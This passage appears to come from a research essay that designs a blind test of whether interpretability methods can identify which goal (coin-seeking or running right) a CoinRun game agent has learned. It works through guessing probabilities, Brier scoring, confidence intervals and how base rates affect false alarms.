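6. A comparison group makes the same predictions from recordings of ordinary play and a description of the training, without seeing the networks.
7. The training team publishes the results from the shifted levels.

Separating the fourth and fifth steps shows how much the investigators depend on knowing the candidates. That knowledge made a difference in Adebayo's user study. The rules should also forbid pasting a coin into the middle of an ordinary image, because anyone who can do that can run the distinguishing test. Erasing things from ordinary images is a borderline case, and the investigators could make one set of predictions before erasing anything and another afterwards.

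The organizers should also decide whether the investigators may practise on agents whose goals they know. If they may, the test measures whether a marker learned from one set of agents works on others. If not, it measures whether someone can identify an agent's goal without that practice, as a developer with a single agent would have to do.

### What the scores would mean

If the investigators are only guessing, each answer has a one in two chance of being right. The chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right is

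(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.0059

or about 0.6%. The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right.

The coin tosses in the third step matter because if the investigators knew there were exactly ten agents of each kind, they would label ten of each, and each mistake would cause another. The chance of getting at least 16 right by guessing would then be about 1.2%. Reporting only the best of several attempts has a larger effect. If ten teams guessed independently, the chance that at least one got at least 16 right would be about 6%.

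A test on twenty agents is enough to rule out guessing but not to measure accuracy precisely. If the method gets 16 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 56% to 94%. A method that was right 80% of the time would get fewer than the 16 needed to pass in 37% of such tests, so a single failure would not prove it useless.

The written probabilities give more detail. A standard way to score them is the Brier score, the average of

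(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that the agent seeks the coin, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and lower is better. A confident 0.9 costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so investigators do best by stating what they believe. To show that looking inside the networks helped, they would have to beat the comparison group as well as chance.

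A good result on a balanced set of agents can also mislead a developer if few of the developer's own agents pursue the proxy. Suppose a method flags 90% of agents that pursue the proxy and clears 90% of those that don't. If 5% of 1,000 agents pursue it, the method correctly flags 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged agents, or 32%, actually pursue the proxy.

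| Share of agents with the proxy | Alarms that are true | All-clears that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 32% |

If 5% of agents are affected, then for 90% of alarms to be true, the method could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 950 unaffected agents in every 1,000. To be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate that low, a tester would have to try the method on about 570 unaffected agents and get no false alarms. No study of proxies in game-playing agents has come close to that.

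CoinRun agents rarely differ by seed in which goal they learn, so a method that always answered "runs right" would score well without examining them. It would therefore be easier to start blind tests with new copies of the bracket-string models or with maze agents whose colour preferences depend on the seed.
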